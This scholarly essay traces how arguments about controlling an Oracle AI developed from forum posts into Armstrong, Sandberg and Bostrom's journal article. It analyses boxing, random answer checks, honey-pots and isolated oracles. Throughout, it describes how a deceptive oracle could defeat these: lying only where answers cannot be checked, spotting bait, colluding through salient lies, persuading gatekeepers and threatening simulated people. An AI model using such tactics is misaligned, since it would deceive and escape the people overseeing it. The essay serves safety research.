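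The hardest terms to define are space and time. Armstrong gives the example of a rule that it is not a crime to kill someone painlessly, for the sake of some other good, if that person will die within a microsecond anyway. The rule permits almost nothing if "microsecond" has its usual meaning, but an oracle that could redefine its own clock so that a century counted as a microsecond would be free to kill nearly anyone. He notes that people have never had to guard against this because they have had little experience with beings that can change their own clocks.

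A rule can also lose its meaning if the oracle discovers new physics. *Thinking Inside the Box* cites some attempts to treat such changes formally in a footnote, including a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc on what he called ontological crises. Nobody had yet defined space and time properly, but Armstrong believed that once programmers did, they could easily add many other restrictions, such as a time limit for each answer.

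Training by feedback avoids the need for exact definitions. The builders reward good behaviour and let the oracle form its own concepts. Armstrong suggests it could learn about time from the ticking of a clock, and about space from having a body. If it understood the builders' concepts as they intended, it would follow the purpose of a restriction as well as its wording. Such concepts might also survive a change in physics better than written rules.

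The objection is that nobody can be sure what the oracle has learned, even if they can read its code. A footnote compares one form of the problem to overfitting, in which a machine learning program fits its training examples too closely and then fails on new ones. For example, an oracle might learn to be truthful, or it might learn to say whatever its trainers believe to be true. The two rules give the same answers as long as the trainers are right, but different answers on the questions that people need an oracle for. Armstrong thinks the risk is especially great when training ends, because the same concepts may mean something different to an oracle in a new role.

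He doesn't recommend relying on training, but he wants researchers to understand it well because he thinks it very possible that people will train a self-improving AI mainly through human feedback.

By contrast, a utility function is easier to check but harder to write. "Thinking Inside the Box" treats this approach as very hard, even for an oracle. The conference paper adds that anyone who could design a Friendly oracle could most likely design any kind of Friendly AI and would not need to restrict it to answering questions. The realistic hope is to borrow parts of the theory as extra precautions, such as making the oracle heavily discount the future or be indifferent to the effects of its answers.

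### Catching a dishonest oracle

Checks and balances might also encourage an oracle to behave well, because it would risk being caught if it didn't. The simplest check is to test randomly chosen answers, and Armstrong says that exhaustively testing a thousand of them would give "a pretty good estimate" of how trustworthy the oracle is.

If a fraction p of an AI's answers is false, the chance that a thousand random checks find no error is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%, so if the keepers find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that. Medical researchers use the same formula when a small trial finds no cases of a side effect, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*. For larger samples, they can approximate the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of patients.

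An error rate of 0.3% still allows about 3,000 false answers in a million. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the keepers would have to check about three million answers and find no mistakes. The calculation also counts every false answer equally, regardless of how much harm it could do. An oracle that gave a single disastrous answer about a vaccine would score better than one that was wrong about the boiling points of 3,000 solvents, which would only be a nuisance.

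*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that medical researchers who detect no harm can't conclude that a treatment causes none, and that they should ask how thorough their methods of detection were. The same applies to an oracle whose answers are correct but incomplete. Unless testers also look for omissions, they will pass a true answer that leaves out a fatal side effect.

The threat of being caught is also weaker than it seems. Suppose the oracle will answer a million questions, and its keepers will check a thousand of the answers and destroy it if they find a lie. A single lie has a one in a thousand chance of being discovered, so the oracle gains on average by telling it if the lie is worth more than about a thousandth of what the oracle would lose by being destroyed.

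Tests of this kind require questions that people could answer for themselves, given enough time. If the keepers ask only such questions, the oracle saves them work but tells them nothing they couldn't have discovered on their own. If they also ask harder questions, their sample can't show whether those answers are true, because an oracle could tell the truth wherever people can check and lie everywhere else.

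Another check is to leave something the oracle wants, such as extra computing power or the answer it is looking for, in a place it is forbidden to enter. Armstrong considers these "honey-pots" valuable during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence. He compares them to the apple in the garden of Eden, which was a worthwhile test only because Adam and Eve were not smarter than God.

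An oracle's intelligence affects how much its keepers can learn by offering it bait. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of all oracles are trustworthy and never take the bait. If untrustworthy ones take it 90% of the time, an oracle that leaves it alone is trustworthy with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the untrustworthy ones are clever enough to take it only 1% of the time, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.495), or just over 50%, so the keepers have learned almost nothing.

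Armstrong's last check is to ask the same question of several oracles that can't communicate. A lie works only if they all tell the same one, which is unlikely to happen by chance if their designs and motives differ. Each may then find it safest to tell the truth. He thinks limiting the information they receive would help by keeping them from learning about one another's motives.

This works best when there are many possible lies. If the answer is a number with a thousand possible values, two oracles that each choose a wrong value at random will agree about once in a thousand times. With "yes", "no" and "undetermined" there are only two wrong answers, so they will agree half the time. With only "yes" and "no" there is one wrong answer, so they will always agree. Short answers therefore make persuasion harder but collusion easier, and the keepers can't simply add up the benefits of the two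 methods.

Even with a thousand possible answers, the oracles might give the same false one. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, another book the article cites, that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two strangers trying to name the same number might both say 1. Two superintelligent oracles might both choose a lie that stands out to them but that no human would notice.

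### Simulated minds and the oracle's own status

The article then turns to harm that the oracle might do inside the box. The best way to predict how people will behave may be to simulate human minds in great detail. On some views in the philosophy of mind, those simulated people would be conscious and have feelings and moral rights. An oracle asked how voters would react to a new tax might create thousands of them and delete them once it had its answer. The article points out that the oracle could routinely commit mass murder in this way without intending any wrong.

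An oracle with worse motives might threaten to torture the people it simulates unless its keepers obeyed. In Armstrong's puzzle about Dave and the boxed AI, the threat was against copies of the gatekeeper, but threatening strangers could also work on anyone who cares about them.

Confining the oracle and restricting it to short answers don't protect the people it simulates. Resetting it could make things worse. If it simulates 10,000 people to answer each question and its operators restore an earlier state after each answer, a hundred questions would end a million lives. Less computing power would limit the number of minds, but it would also limit what the oracle can predict. That leaves motivational control, but a rule against simulating conscious beings would need a definition of consciousness precise enough for a machine to apply. Modelling a voter as a list of preferences is presumably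 harmless, while copying a complete brain might not be, and nobody knows at what point between the two the rule should start to forbid a simulation.

The argument assumes that a simulated mind can be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can dismiss the worry about the simulated people, but the threat of torture could still work on a gatekeeper who is less certain.

The oracle itself might also matter morally, which would make many of the methods of control objectionable. It would be abominable to confine a person for life, erase his memory after every conversation and surround his room with explosives. A serious risk to everyone alive might justify some of this treatment, but the oracle's owners would need to show that each restriction reduced the risk, because the restrictions themselves could harm the oracle. They might try to build an oracle that enjoys its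 situation, though it may be wrong to create a mind that is content to be a prisoner.

The conflict between safety and the machine's interests has since become a subject of its own. In *AI Welfare Risks*, Moret (2025) argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare, and that reinforcement learning and restrictions on their behaviour could harm them. This concern would apply to training an AI's motives as well as to confining it. He sees a partial tension with AI safety and proposes policies that companies could adopt to reduce the welfare risks.

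### Whether an oracle is easier to make safe

"Thinking Inside the Box" makes two claims about oracles that are hard to reconcile. According to section 4.2.3, on utility functions, the friendliness problem for an oracle is "not much simpler" than for other AIs. In the conclusion, the authors call the problems of accuracy and containment "strictly simpler" than the problem of making general AI safe, and give this as a reason to favour oracles.

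The statements don't contradict each other if taken literally. In mathematics, "strictly" only rules out equality, so 99 is strictly less than 100 but not much less. But a difference that small would be a poor reason to redirect a field of research.

The two statements fit together better, and also fit the conference paper, if "not much simpler" applies to an oracle with harmless goals and "strictly simpler" to one that is accurate and contained, whatever its goals. The oracle's problem is simpler in this second sense because a solution to general safety also provides a safe oracle, but not the reverse. Anyone who had built a safe AI that acts in the world could tell it to sit in a room and answer questions, whereas an oracle that is safe only inside its box could be disastrous in charge of a factory.

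Bostrom later gave a reason to think the difference might be large. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, quotes his argument that specifying how a superintelligence should behave in the world in general seems extremely difficult, because it would mean settling every trade-off in every situation. Bostrom argues that it might be feasible to specify how it should behave in one particular situation, and an oracle is the standard example. Danaher replies that the AI's idea of a small and limited effect would still have to match the human one, and that this is a significant engineering challenge.

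His reply matters most for the oracle's answers. If containment means only that the machine has no physical way out, engineers may achieve it, but "Thinking Inside the Box" holds that persuasion would remain. If it also means that the oracle never manipulates anyone, somebody has to define manipulation. Most people would say that a doctor who uses accurate statistics to frighten a patient into giving up smoking is informing him, but a salesman who uses equally accurate statistics to frighten him into buying insurance he doesn't need is manipulating him. The difference lies partly in whose interests the speaker serves, and a machine that could always tell informing from manipulating would already understand much of what makes an AI Friendly.

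How much simpler it is to make an oracle safe than a general AI therefore depends on what people ask it. If they ask technical questions with short, checkable answers, the builders don't need to define manipulation very exactly, and the task may be far easier. It is probably "not much simpler" if people want open-ended advice on how to run a country. "Thinking Inside the Box" applies the "not much simpler" conclusion to oracles in general, which is more than its analysis supports.

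### The authors' conclusion

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call their survey of control methods a "generally discouraging exercise", the same verdict as in the conference paper. They think physical methods belong in every design but are not enough, and they find the other methods "variously insufficient, problematic, or even downright dangerous". They attribute this to how little work people had done, not to the problem being hopeless. Control methods in other fields have had long practical refinement or extensive theoretical study, while those for AI had had neither. They think even the failures are useful if they make people less ready to dismiss the problem.

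"Thinking Inside the Box" still favours research on oracles. It argues that accuracy and containment are simpler problems, and that an oracle's builders have more ways to control it. Physical and epistemic control mostly depend on having the AI in a box, and the box makes many kinds of motivational control more effective. Builders can't limit an AI that runs a power grid to three possible replies, or restore it to an earlier state after every decision.

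Having more methods of control helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If five independent methods each had a 30% chance of failing, the chance that all five failed would be 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. But an oracle clever enough to persuade its gatekeeper may also be able to recognise the honey-pot, coordinate with the other oracles and guess which answers people can check. If that one ability lets it defeat all five methods, the chance that all five fail is close to 30%. The article doesn't estimate how correlated the failures of its methods are.

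## Which forum arguments the article kept, dropped or reorganised

Many of the arguments in *Thinking Inside the Box* had appeared earlier on a mailing list or blog. The table traces the main ones from the earliest source found, through Armstrong's conference paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, to the journal article.

| Argument | Earliest source found | Conference paper | Journal article | What happened |
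|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boxed AI can persuade its keepers | Bostrom's 1997 essay | The main danger | The weak point of any box | Kept |
| "No effect on the world" is hard to define | *Dreams of Friendliness*: a spinning hard drive | Waste heat and a laser | A stray electron | Kept |
| New physics could make rules meaningless | *Dreams of Friendliness*: unknown parts of the world | Electrons that turn out not to exist | The same worry, with references to formal work | Kept |
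| Accuracy depends on human concepts | *Dreams of Friendliness* | Barely discussed | "AI-complete" | Kept in a weaker form |
| Answering requires goals | *Dreams of Friendliness* | One clause | An assumed utility function | Argument dropped |
| A predictor may need no goals | Shane's comments, 2008 | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Hitler and Gandhi would want the same oracle | Conference paper | A main reason to prefer oracles | Only "strictly simpler" | Reduced to its conclusion |
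| Recommended technology may hide a flaw | A 2008 comment about a harvesting robot | "Poison pills" | Absent | Dropped |
| People may come to depend on the oracle | Conference paper | One clause | Absent | Dropped |
| Keepers can limit the oracle's input | The 2011 draft, as cited in the conference paper | Ranked last of three methods | Absent as a method | Dropped |
| AIs can keep one another in check | Sandberg's 2001 talk | Isolated oracles answer the same question | The same | Narrowed |
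| False surroundings can control an AI | An email list, by 2008 | Layers of simulated computers | The same | Given a new purpose |

The conference paper came out after the article, but it gives the best clues to what the 2011 draft contained. Its bibliography lists more than a dozen works that Armstrong never cites in the text, including Asimov's "Runaround", Caplan's chapter on totalitarian government, and Stephen Cook's 1971 paper, which founded the theory of NP-complete problems. The term "AI-complete" is modelled on "NP-complete". The journal article cites Asimov and Caplan, so Armstrong probably copied the bibliography from the long draft. If he did, the draft already dealt with robot laws and tyrannical owners.

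It is harder to tell what the authors cut. Armstrong attributes only one of the missing arguments, the limits on the oracle's input, to the draft. He may have written the passages on Hitler and Gandhi, hidden flaws and dependence specially for the conference. "Dropped" in the table therefore means the argument existed before the article came out and is not in the printed version, not necessarily that anyone deleted it.

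### What the authors kept

Yudkowsky's AI-box games were the best-known evidence that an AI could talk its way out of its box. Armstrong reports them in two simplified sentences. He gives the stake as $10, which was true only of the first game, and doesn't mention that the last three were for thousands of dollars.

Armstrong then adds an argument that doesn't depend on the games or their secret transcripts. Yudkowsky had asked people to imagine guarding an AI, and many could think of nothing that would persuade them to let it out. Armstrong asks his readers to imagine being the oracle, with the abilities of a committee of brilliant, persuasive people who work together perfectly at high speed. Most readers will find it easier to think of ways out than of an argument that would defeat them as guards. The exercise is still weak evidence, because someone planning an imaginary escape doesn't face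 a gatekeeper who answers back.

The journal article replaces the spinning hard drive from 2008 with a stray electron to make the same point about effects too small to notice. Yudkowsky had used the hard drive to attack a rule against all effects. In the conference paper, Armstrong wanted a rule that allows waste heat but not a laser, so he had to say which effects count. A limit on power wouldn't be enough, because an ordinary computer harmlessly gives off hundreds of watts of heat, while a laser of a few watts can burn skin and one of a thousandth of a watt can carry a message.

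In 2005, Bostrom proposed limits on an oracle's time and circuits that depended on someone stating safe rules. Armstrong proposed similar limits, but added "if we can define those" after the limit on resources, so Bostrom's condition was still unmet.

The worry about changes in physics also has a clear forerunner in Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness*. He pointed out that people once didn't know they were made of cells, and that a superintelligence might similarly discover parts of the world that nobody has a word for. He asked how an instruction to do the right thing could survive such a discovery. Armstrong's corresponding example is an oracle that finds electrons don't exist.

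These two cases cause different problems. The discovery of cells left the word "person" still referring to people, though it raised new questions, such as whether cells growing in a dish belong to the person they came from. But if a rule forbids the oracle to send more than a billion electrons out of its box, and electrons don't exist, the oracle obeys the rule whatever it does.

"Thinking Inside the Box" kept the problem of accuracy but made a weaker claim about it. Yudkowsky's "FAI-complete" oracle had to know what people mean by "the right thing". The article calls accurate answering only AI-complete. An AI can work out what someone means by a question about malaria without sharing that person's values. The article could therefore treat accuracy and Friendliness as separate problems, which Yudkowsky's example had combined. The draft already covered accuracy by December 2011, when Armstrong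 referred a LessWrong reader to it on that point.

Yudkowsky also asked why people would need to question an oracle that knew what they should ask. Armstrong likewise saw little purpose in a fully Friendly oracle, but wanted builders to borrow parts of Friendly AI theory.

### What they left out

The claim that answering requires goals was central to Yudkowsky's case. In the conference paper, Armstrong writes only that intelligence "implies the ability to achieve goals", so a superintelligence should be better than people at achieving its own. That follows from his definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that every machine giving useful answers has goals. "Thinking Inside the Box" assumes a utility function and discusses how to shape it.

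With this assumption, "Thinking Inside the Box" avoids a dispute that the 2008 commenters never settled. When Shane asked why his predictor would want more resources, Tim Tyler linked to Steve Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives", in which Omohundro argues that machines with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The reply was that this didn't apply to a predictor. Tyler's side answered that a machine that optimises might grab resources, while one that doesn't optimise isn't an intelligent agent and has no clear use. Armstrong cites the same paper as a model for studying problems that many AI designs share.

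A later commenter on the 2008 post compared the dispute to an argument about electronics. Engineers can build any digital circuit using only components called NOR gates, or using only components called NAND gates, so building a circuit from NOR gates doesn't show that it needs them. Likewise, designing a question-answerer around a utility function doesn't prove that every question-answerer contains one.

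Leaving out the predictor matters because the article's control methods would work differently on it. Shane's machine has no motives for its builders to shape, and a honey-pot wouldn't tempt it because it isn't trying to get anything. Random checks would still measure how often it was wrong. Shane thought the danger came from the people who used it, and a survey of ways to control a machine wouldn't obviously cover that risk.

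The omission matters because predictors may be a likely design. In 2008, one commenter expected people to build a forecasting oracle before a question-answering one. It would predict its next data from its past data, and he noted that its users would find it hard even to ask it how to take over the world. Armstrong doesn't choose between designs. He says some might make rules or utility functions unusable, but he discusses every method because nobody knows which design will succeed. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's 2014 book allows that an oracle could be either a tool or an agent restricted to answering questions.

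According to the Hitler and Gandhi argument, oracles were easier to make safe because their builders could leave out most of the values on which people disagree. The journal article keeps the claim that accuracy and containment are "strictly simpler" than general safety but omits this reason. Replies on LessWrong may have persuaded the authors that the argument was weak, or the authors may have thought it unsuitable for a philosophy journal. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The omission makes the claim harder to assess, because readers who doubt it can no longer point to the step they reject.

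The loss of the conference paper's warnings about dependence and about hidden flaws, which Armstrong calls "poison pills", is more serious. Both dangers exist even if the oracle is never released. Its keepers could keep it boxed and still build a power station from plans that contain a hidden flaw.

People can come to depend on an oracle even if it has no bad motive. After a city has followed an honest oracle's instructions for treating its water for twenty years, the engineers who knew how to do the work themselves may have retired. Operators could still shut the oracle down and restart it, as the journal article assumes, but the city might have no safe water while it was off. Restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no" would make it harder for it to hide a flaw in a long design, but the city could come to depend on those answers too.

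The discussion of limits on input is the only passage that probably disappeared between the draft and the printed article. Armstrong credits the draft with his ranking of resets, fake levels of reality and limits on input, but the article includes only the first two. The authors may have removed the third because they thought it the least useful. However, Armstrong's citation doesn't prove that the draft discussed it at length.

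The article keeps part of the idea by assuming an oracle whose operators can disconnect the module that holds its background knowledge. This lets them control what the oracle knows before they question it, but not what it learns from their questions. Both kinds of knowledge matter in Armstrong's 2010 puzzle, because the boxed AI has to know its keeper well to copy him.

### From objections to methods

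Yudkowsky organised his 2008 post around mistakes in human thinking, numbered to continue a list from the day before. For instance, people imagine that a machine's mind works like their own, or picture only the normal course of events. He gave boxes and rules against side effects as examples of these mistakes. "Thinking Inside the Box" uses the methods as headings and applies the old objections to evaluate each one.

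"Thinking Inside the Box" kept parts of ideas that had failed as complete solutions. In the 2008 comments, a reader named Aron suggested creating many AIs with competing goals. If one wanted to fill the universe with smiling faces, the others would have a reason to report or stop it, because it would interfere with their own plans. Another commenter, Carl, replied that the AIs might make deals with one another and form the smallest coalition that could win, which probably wouldn't include humans.

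The economist Robin Hanson was more hopeful. He argued that human institutions make it hard to exclude most people from the benefits of cooperation, and that AIs might use similar institutions. Carl, evidently Carl Shulman, answered that many governments already exploit their populations, and that AIs could copy themselves, return to saved versions and change their own psychology. He said he was writing a paper on the subject, probably the one that Armstrong later cited for his "super-committee" of copied AIs.

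Armstrong's version of mutual checking, in which isolated oracles answer the same question, is much narrower than Aron's. The oracles cannot negotiate, and they don't have to defend people from one another or run a society together. Armstrong's co-author Sandberg had proposed balancing powerful AIs or institutions against one another in a 2001 talk, so the general idea need not have come from the thread.

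The argument about false surroundings changed more. Yudkowsky ended his post with a suggestion from an email list that people could box an AI and feed it fake inputs, so that it would believe it could punish its enemies and, satisfied, go on working. He called this the silliest example he could remember. The draft took fake levels of reality seriously, but for a different purpose. The emailed plan required the AI to believe the illusion completely, while the Oxford method can work if the oracle merely suspects that its escape route leads to another test.

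Separating the methods also made them easier to compare. Armstrong, for example, could rank training, written rules and utility functions by how easily people can check the result. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky would have treated all three as ways to get a machine to do what its makers wanted, and objected to any that relied on an undefined human idea.

The classification shows where Yudkowsky's objection applies. He concluded that "There is no nontechnical solution to Friendly AI", meaning that people can't make a machine safe with everyday ideas about objects, causes and minds. This is a strong objection to a rule such as "answer what we meant", but a weaker one to a concrete wall, which blocks a machine whether or not the machine shares its builders' idea of a wall. Against walls, he needed the separate argument that people can be persuaded to open the door.

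The classification left out his claim that proposals for oracles all fail because each moves the problem of Friendly AI to a less obvious place. Another 2008 commenter made a similar argument. He wrote that to help people design a Friendly AI, an oracle would have to come closer to the right goal than they could, yet stop before adopting that goal itself. He compared this to finding a needle in a haystack and then dropping it. His argument assumes that an oracle can't describe a goal without sharing it, though a well-designed predictor might be able to. It does explain why many different proposals might fail in the same way.

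In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, Muehlhauser (2012) sorted the proposals into kinds but kept the unifying claim that oracles, with or without goals, were either unsafe or as hard to build safely as a Friendly AI. His taxonomy, published in March 2012 between the article's draft and its acceptance by the journal, shows that classifying the proposals didn't require dropping that claim. However, he classified machines, whereas "Thinking Inside the Box" classified methods of control.

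The conference paper discusses the difficulty of conveying human concepts to a machine under both rules and training, but doesn't give it a name. Readers who want to know whether one discovery would solve all these problems have to connect them themselves.

The article discusses the factors on Wei Dai's list of what makes an oracle safe or dangerous, but he had warned in January 2012 that they "interact in complex ways". For example, resetting an oracle may be a good precaution if it receives unrelated technical questions, but a poor one if its keepers repeat to it everything it said the day before.

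### Whether the "safe questions" thread shaped section 3.1

Section 3.1 of the journal article discusses which questions to ask. Armstrong requested suggestions on that subject on 27 January 2012, and Wei Dai replied with his comment. The journal accepted *Thinking Inside the Box* on 24 May, so the authors had almost four months to use the replies.

The main ideas in the section seem to be older. In 2005, Bostrom wrote about the need to restrict the questions people ask an oracle, and Armstrong's conference paper cites Bostrom's 2009 work on information hazards for the danger that answers can pose. The conference paper also favours highly technical questions when the keepers are trying to hide the real world from the oracle.

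The thread and Section 3.1 also differ in emphasis. The commenter Humbug pointed out that a "safe" question could mean one whose answer people can't misuse, or one that the oracle can answer without consuming the universe. Many replies dealt with the second meaning. One of the most popular, by grouchymusicologist, recommended asking only questions that people know a computer can handle, or that the oracle could easily prove unsolvable. Section 3.1 deals more with harmful answers and with how well the oracle must understand people to answer.

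Two forum comments resemble parts of the article. A commenter named billswift said people need to be able to check an answer even if they needed the AI to find it, and "Thinking Inside the Box" also favours answers that people can test. But the conference paper already relies on checkable answers for its random tests. James Miller suggested asking the oracle whether it feared it was in a simulation run by a more powerful AI that was testing its friendliness. This resembles the article's fake levels of reality, which Armstrong attributes to the 2011 draft.

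Wei Dai and James Miller aren't in the acknowledgements, though many of the other commenters used pseudonyms. The thread therefore probably came too late to supply the section's main advice, but it may have influenced smaller points. This conclusion depends partly on how closely the conference paper follows the draft. Armstrong could have revised the paper after his October 2011 talk, so its ideas aren't necessarily older than the thread.

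### From a recurring mistake to a research programme

Yudkowsky and Armstrong both start by observing that people keep proposing oracles. Yudkowsky writes about what happens when someone "reinvents the Oracle AI" and sets out to explain what that person has overlooked. Armstrong introduces the oracle as "another solution that is often proposed" and asks how dangerous it is, whether a box helps, and what else could reduce the risk.

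Yudkowsky and Armstrong disagreed less about the dangers than about what to do next. Yudkowsky said he wasn't calling an oracle impossible, and Armstrong accepted that a box couldn't make a superintelligence safe by itself. But Yudkowsky took the failures as evidence that people had to solve the hard problems of Friendly AI, while Armstrong thought they showed how little work anyone had done on control. He suggested that a few good ideas might be enough to define space and time for a programmer.

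His optimism is easier to defend for confining an oracle than for getting helpful answers from it. Someone might define the inside of a box exactly without being able to define a helpful answer, and that partial solution would still be useful. But an oracle needs both definitions, and Yudkowsky's objection about what the programmers meant applies to every question they ask. Progress on defining space and time would do little to resolve that difficulty.

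In 2008, a commenter named Lara asked Yudkowsky why he didn't put all his efforts into preventing superintelligence. Armstrong raises the same objection to his own project but rejects it as too extreme. He does allow that campaigning against general AI might have a "tiny but real effect".

Bostrom had been open to oracles since at least 2005, though without a settled opinion, so the article did not mark his conversion from Yudkowsky's view. In 2012 he and his co-authors recommended research on oracles, while agreeing with many of the objections that Yudkowsky had used against oracles.

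Yudkowsky used failed proposals to persuade people that they were thinking about AI in the wrong way. Armstrong instead wanted researchers to collect the failures, because he thought a list of approaches to avoid would be "invaluable" and might slow AI research if it went in a dangerous direction.

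## What peer review and journal conventions changed

At the end of the conference paper, Armstrong finds "strong grounds" for directing research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles. In the journal article, he, Bostrom and Sandberg find only "grounds" for exploring them. A referee or one of his co-authors may have asked for the weaker wording, or Armstrong may have reconsidered it himself.

No referee's report is public, and no account of the review has turned up from Müller or any of the authors. Oxford's record for *Thinking inside the box* marks it as peer reviewed, so referees read it, but the acknowledgements don't mention any. What they changed can therefore only be inferred by comparing texts. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is a poor substitute for an earlier version of the article, because Armstrong wrote it alone and at half the length. The older title and abstract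 in Oxford's record make a better comparison, though together they have fewer than 150 words.

### When the journal accepted the article

Oxford's record gives the acceptance date as 24 May 2012. The publisher registered the article's DOI, its permanent identifier, on 5 June and put the text online the next day. Oxford's publication date of 1 June may stand for the whole month. The printed issue is dated November.

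The conference paper's bibliography dates the article to 2011 but lists it as accepted. The journal may have accepted it provisionally that year, or Armstrong may have updated the entry in 2012. Müller's introduction to the conference volume, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), is dated 16 May, eight days before the journal's acceptance. If Armstrong had finished the conference paper by then, he already knew or expected that the journal would take the article. But the book didn't come out until September, and he could have edited his online copy at any time.

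The journal could formally accept a paper some time after deciding to print it. It received Müller's *Introduction* (2012) to the special issue on 31 January and accepted it on 18 May, three and a half months later, although Müller was the guest editor and the journal was almost certain to print his introduction. This makes it more plausible that the journal also decided on the oracle article before formally accepting it, but does not show that it did.

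Readers could also mistake "Thinking Inside the Box" for part of the special issue. PT-AI had promised a double issue of the journal for the invited papers, and Müller wrote in October 2011 of two special volumes. Only one special issue appeared in 2012, with five papers besides the introduction. But Armstrong's talk was not invited, and nothing connects his article with the special issue that never appeared. According to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 22*, the article appeared in an ordinary issue, between an article on robots and the problem of consciousness and one on the logic of giving up beliefs.

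The article appeared online only thirteen days after its acceptance on 24 May, so any substantial change was almost certainly made before it was accepted. If the referees had sent their comments by the end of 2011, the authors were revising while LessWrong readers were criticising Armstrong's arguments in December and January. In that case, even a complete set of drafts might not show whose objection prompted a change.

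### The title and the abstracts

The article was first described as being about "using and controlling" an oracle. Armstrong still used that order when he told LessWrong readers, in *Brain emulations and Oracle AI*, that a recording of his talk was online. The printed subtitle is "Controlling and Using an Oracle AI". The new order suits the contents better, since most of the article is about control, but nobody has said who suggested it.

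The old title still appears in Oxford's record, which dates from 2017, on LessWrong's wiki, and on the page that FHI posted for *Thinking inside the box* in December 2015. A reader who finds both titles might think they belong to different papers.

The abstracts differ more from the conference paper's than from each other:

| | Conference paper | Oxford's record | Printed article |
|---|---|---|---|
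| What an oracle is | A confined AI that can only answer questions | An AI that acts only by answering questions | The same |
| Safety | "strictly safer than general AIs" | "might be safer than unrestricted AI" | The same |
| What may be flawed | "goals or motivation systems" | The same | "motivation system" |
| Dangers named | Traps, social engineering and dependence | None | None |
| The general problem of safety | No comment on its difficulty | Harder than expected | The same |

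The two safety claims differ substantially. "Strictly safer" means that an oracle is always less dangerous, while "might be safer" allows that it may be no safer. The weaker claim already appears in Oxford's abstract, under the old title. If that abstract comes from the 2011 draft, as seems likely, the authors hedged the claim before the journal's referees could have asked them to. However, whoever created the record in 2017 could have copied the abstract from a manuscript that the authors had already revised after review.

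The definition of an oracle also changed. The conference abstract includes confinement in the definition. The other two abstracts leave it out, so they also cover an AI on an open network whose only goal is to answer questions. This broader definition is closer to how Bostrom, who co-authored the article but not the conference paper, had used the word in 2005.

The printed abstract differs only slightly from Oxford's. It hyphenates "human-level", cuts "goals or" from the phrase about flawed motives, splits a long sentence in two, and replaces "this form of limited AI" with "an Oracle AI". A copy-editor could have made all of these changes, and none of them alters the paper's claims.

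### A weaker recommendation and a missing number

The change from "strong grounds" to "grounds" is harder to explain. The recommendation also differs, since one version favours directing research towards oracles, which assumes that they are the right thing to build, while the other favours a project to explore them, which could lead to the conclusion that nobody should build one.

Referees often ask authors to claim less, but the conference paper had also gone through review. Its reviewers judged a long abstract without knowing who had written it, and then the full text, stages Müller called "two high hurdles". Unless the published chapter differs from Armstrong's own copy, the phrases "strictly safer" and "strong grounds" made it through both stages. Review alone doesn't remove such phrases, though a philosophy journal's referees might have been stricter than a conference's.

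Bostrom is at least as likely a source of the caution. He had told SL4 in 2005 that he had no settled opinion about oracles, and he would have had good reason to object to a strong recommendation under his name. Armstrong could write what he liked in his own chapter, even if he thanked Bostrom and Sandberg for their help with it.

LessWrong readers had also objected to the recommendation itself. In the comments on *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, one critic told Armstrong that an oracle advanced enough to be useful would be a big step towards a fully general AI, so working on oracles instead of Friendly AI would make an unfriendly AI more likely. "Grounds to explore" is easier to defend against this than "strong grounds to direct", because exploration includes finding out whether the critic was right. Armstrong had linked the draft in that thread, but without knowing how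 its conclusion was worded, there is no way to tell whether he changed it in response to the objection.

The third difference is in the account of the AI-box games. In the conference paper, Yudkowsky talks his way out in "three out five" [sic] attempts. In the article he does so "often", so readers can no longer see that he failed twice. A referee who wanted better evidence would normally have asked for more detail, such as the number of games and the stakes, but one who thought five secret role-plays were no evidence at all might have objected to presenting them as a success rate. It is equally possible that the word in the article had always been "often" and that Armstrong added the figure when he wrote the conference paper.

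Limited print space probably explains little. "Thinking Inside the Box" runs to 26 pages, and three other articles in the same volume are longer, at 27, 28 and 28 pages. The journal had no fixed limit that would have forced the authors to drop a page on Hitler and Gandhi or on hidden flaws in technology, though an editor could still have asked for cuts.

### Turning web pages into references

The article has the usual parts of a philosophy paper, with an abstract, keywords, numbered sections and a list of references by author and year. Armstrong's conference paper already had all of these, so the journal's referees did not add them. The list of references did change, and it shows more signs of tidying than the text does.

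*Thinking Inside the Box* lists 38 references. They include John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on expected utility theory, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, Schelling's book on strategy, and an article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. Eleven were written or co-written by at least one of the article's three authors, including eight by Bostrom. Five are papers or pages whose listings or web addresses connect them with the Singularity Institute, four by Yudkowsky and one by Shulman. One reference is a page on LessWrong's wiki, but none is a blog post, forum thread or email.

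The conference paper's list has 39 entries, with eight from the institute and LessWrong rather than six. It includes eighteen works that Armstrong never cites, and the article also cites thirteen of these. The other five are Wikipedia's entry on evolutionary algorithms, Cook's paper on NP-completeness, a blog post by Bostrom and Salamon, a draft by Salamon on the institute's website, and an online paper by Hanson on long-term growth. The article cites other works by Salamon and Hanson on closely related subjects, and lists Hanson's as a journal article.

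Other entries changed little but looked more respectable. The conference paper cites Chalmers's article and Bostrom's "Information Hazards" from their websites, while the journal version gives volume and page numbers for both. The journal version also adds Yudkowsky's chapter on AI from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book, so philosophers who distrusted web pages could read his case in an academic volume.

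A referee may have complained about the Wikipedia entry, but any author preparing a manuscript for a journal would probably have removed it anyway. Timing also explains some of the changes, such as the updated entry for "Information Hazards", which had come out in a journal in 2011.

The conference paper lists the LessWrong wiki's page on the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, with no author or date. The journal's reference list gives the same page as "Yudkowsky (2009)". References by author and year need a name and a date, but a wiki page that anyone on the site could edit has no obvious author. Somebody supplied Yudkowsky's name, which makes the page look like a work he wrote alone.

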